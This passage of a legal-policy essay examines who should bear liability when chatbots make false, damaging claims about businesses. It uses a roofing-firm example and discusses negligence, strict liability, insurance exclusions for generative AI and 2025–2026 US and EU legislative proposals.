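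Volokh would limit this duty when a chatbot accurately reports a credible source. The provider wouldn't have to investigate whether the source was right, so a fraudulent roofer couldn't get a newspaper's findings removed just by denying them. This limit addresses much of the concern about abusive complaints. It wouldn't protect the false claim about Tessmore Roofing, because the newspaper article was about another firm.

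Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley object in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that a chatbot writes each answer anew, so there is often nothing to take down. Volokh accepts that filters will miss some versions of a claim and block some harmless text, but he asks only for reasonable steps. His answer is convincing for errors that recur in similar words.

The rule's larger weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to prevent the first error, and a firm that never hears about a false claim can't report it. The rule can also discourage providers from looking for problems because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, a company that corrects its model's false statements creates evidence that it knew about them. They propose that good-faith efforts to remove false statements should not increase a company's liability.

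### Liability for careless design or operation

Volokh also compares chatbots to products with design defects. A plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests several, such as checking that quotations exist, or leaving out the quotation marks if the software can't check.

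Another suggestion comes from a test Volokh ran on GPT-4. GPT-4 generated a claim that a named law professor had faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew it when Volokh asked for more detail. If a follow-up question can expose a false claim, the provider's software could submit that question automatically before showing any accusation. Volokh also notes that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 covered harms such as hate speech and advice on self-harm but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. A company that hasn't considered a risk will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

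Volokh raises the main objections to liability himself in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Lay juries would have to choose between rival technical experts, and companies would pay heavily to defend even the cases they won, which large companies could afford but new competitors might not. Providers might respond by limiting what their chatbots say about real people, including accurate information. Volokh replies that courts have generally allowed such claims against other industries despite similar costs, but he considers negligent design a hard question, partly because damage to reputation is arguably less serious than physical injury.

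To make these cases more predictable, Henderson and colleagues propose that courts stop asking about state of mind, since software has none, and hold a company liable only if it didn't use standard practices for reducing false statements. Companies that followed an agreed list of best practices would have a "safe harbour" from liability. A jury would then decide whether the company followed the list, rather than having to work out how a chatbot should be designed. But the list could quickly become outdated, and the largest companies would probably have the most influence over what went on it.

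### Strict liability

Schneier and Sanders want companies to be as responsible for what their AI systems say as for what their human employees say. Otherwise, they argue, a company could escape responsibility by replacing its writers with software. They accept that liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable, and see no reason for the law to accommodate systems that people can't trust.

Their comparison with employees doesn't fully support strict liability, though, because an American newspaper is not liable for every mistake its reporters make. The comparison better supports treating a chatbot's statements as the company's own. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* proposes a similar test, under which a provider is liable if a human who gave the same advice would be.

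Henderson and colleagues reject strict liability because it could shut down a promising industry. They also warn that broad liability could produce chatbots that only praise people or refuse to discuss them, which could hide the truth about a sexual predator. Truth would still be a defence, but a provider can't be certain which accusations are true.

In the earlier worked example, the false claim reached 40 potential customers and cost the firm $12,000, or $300 per reader. Under strict liability, a provider that earns one cent from an answer would expect to profit from repeating an accusation only if it were at least 99.997 percent sure that the accusation was true. If it earned a dollar, it would still need to be about 99.7 percent sure. The earlier formula, which counted the user's benefit from a true warning, gave a threshold of 95 percent. The provider would withhold too many warnings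 because it pays for false ones but collects little of the value of true ones. A provider that has to take only reasonable care can repeat a well-sourced accusation without having to pay if it turns out to be false.

### The errors nobody sues over

Volokh worries about too much liability, but in Jotwell, where law professors discuss recent scholarship, a review of his article argues that there may be more reason to fear too little. A job applicant who can prove that an employer rejected them over a chatbot's false claim has a strong case. But someone who knows only that a chatbot makes such a claim, and not who has read it, will struggle to prove causation and damages.

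This problem weakens even strict liability. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1,000 firms a year, each in the same position as the roofing firm, but only one in ten finds out. The provider could prevent 800 of these errors by spending $2 million to check accusations against court records. That would save the firms about $9.2 million. But the provider would save only $560,000, because just 80 of the 800 firms would have discovered the error and claimed $7,000 each.

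A provider that cared only about money would therefore skip the check, which would pay for itself only if at least about 36 percent of the victims discovered the error and recovered their full losses. The same figure applies under a negligence rule if courts award damages only for errors the check would have prevented. Larger awards to victims who discover the error could restore the incentive to check, as could a regulator that audits chatbots without waiting for complaints.

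### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident, and the combined cost of accidents and precautions is kept as low as possible. For false claims about businesses, who can avoid the loss most cheaply depends on the error.

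Users can check an answer, but each has to repeat the work. If each of the 40 potential customers spent 15 minutes searching court records, together they would spend ten hours disproving one claim.

Firms know the facts about themselves, but they have to find an error before they can report it, and in the earlier example weekly checks cost them far more than they saved. Once a firm knows about an error, complaining costs it little. Compensating firms for all their losses could weaken their reason to complain promptly, unless courts reduced damages for losses that an earlier complaint would have prevented.

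Chatbot providers control the system and can run the same automatic check for every firm. But they can't look up facts that a firm has never published.

The argument therefore favours making providers responsible for invented accusations that public records can disprove, even before anyone complains. It is weaker for unpublished prices and services, at least until the firm reports the mistake. How to divide the cost when a website runs another company's model is also uncertain, because the website decides where to use the model and which questions to allow, but only the developer can retrain it. Any estimate of the provider's costs should include the true warnings its checks would remove, which are hard to value.

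### What insurers will cover

Liability insurance pays for claims against the policyholder, so the roofing firm's own policy wouldn't compensate it for lost customers. But if a home-repair website published the false claim, the website's insurance could pay the roofing firm. A standard American commercial general liability policy covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and disparagement of products.

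That cover is now shrinking. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes all cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include any chatbot.

Older insurance policies didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have little loss history for setting prices, and that a single fault in an AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once. Lyons expects disputes over how far AI exclusions reach. If an employee writes a false claim about a competitor and uses a chatbot only to correct the grammar, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the employer could argue that it arose out of the employee's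 mistake.

Insurers differ in how they treat AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use new exclusion forms. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). But in September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. Some expressly cover it, though the law firm Fenwick finds exclusions more common.

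Google can probably pay damages itself, but a small website may not be able to. Volokh warned in 2023 that AI companies might be unable to get liability insurance, and the exclusions make that concern more serious. If an uninsured website loses a defamation case and can't pay, the roofer still bears the loss, whatever the liability rule is.

### Proposals to change the law

The Jotwell review predicted that Congress might protect AI companies from defamation suits, as it protected internet companies in 1996. Most of the liability proposals in 2026 instead favored holding AI companies liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. None of the proposals below appears to have become law by early December 2026.

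The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A company that deploys another company's system could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and able to pay. Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). A roofer who never used the chatbot and lost only customers is a much less typical product-liability plaintiff.

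Senator Marsha Blackburn, about whom Google's Gemma generated a false claim of sexual misconduct, released a discussion draft of a bill in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the bill would require AI developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. PYMNTS reports that it would also end Section 230, which would remove one possible defence for providers.

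Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, comes closest to this problem in its general aim. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. However, it focuses on harm done by AI agents, so it may not help someone a chatbot has merely described incorrectly. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, introduced around the same time, that concerns hacking by AI agents.

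Other drafts would override state AI laws. One is the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Another, from Senate negotiators, would combine an override with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Defamation law is mostly state law but isn't specific to AI, so the effect on the roofing firm would depend on how broadly Congress worded the override.

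The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. But it compensates only individuals, for harms such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damage to property, so a roofing company can't use it if it loses customers over a lawsuit that a chatbot invented.
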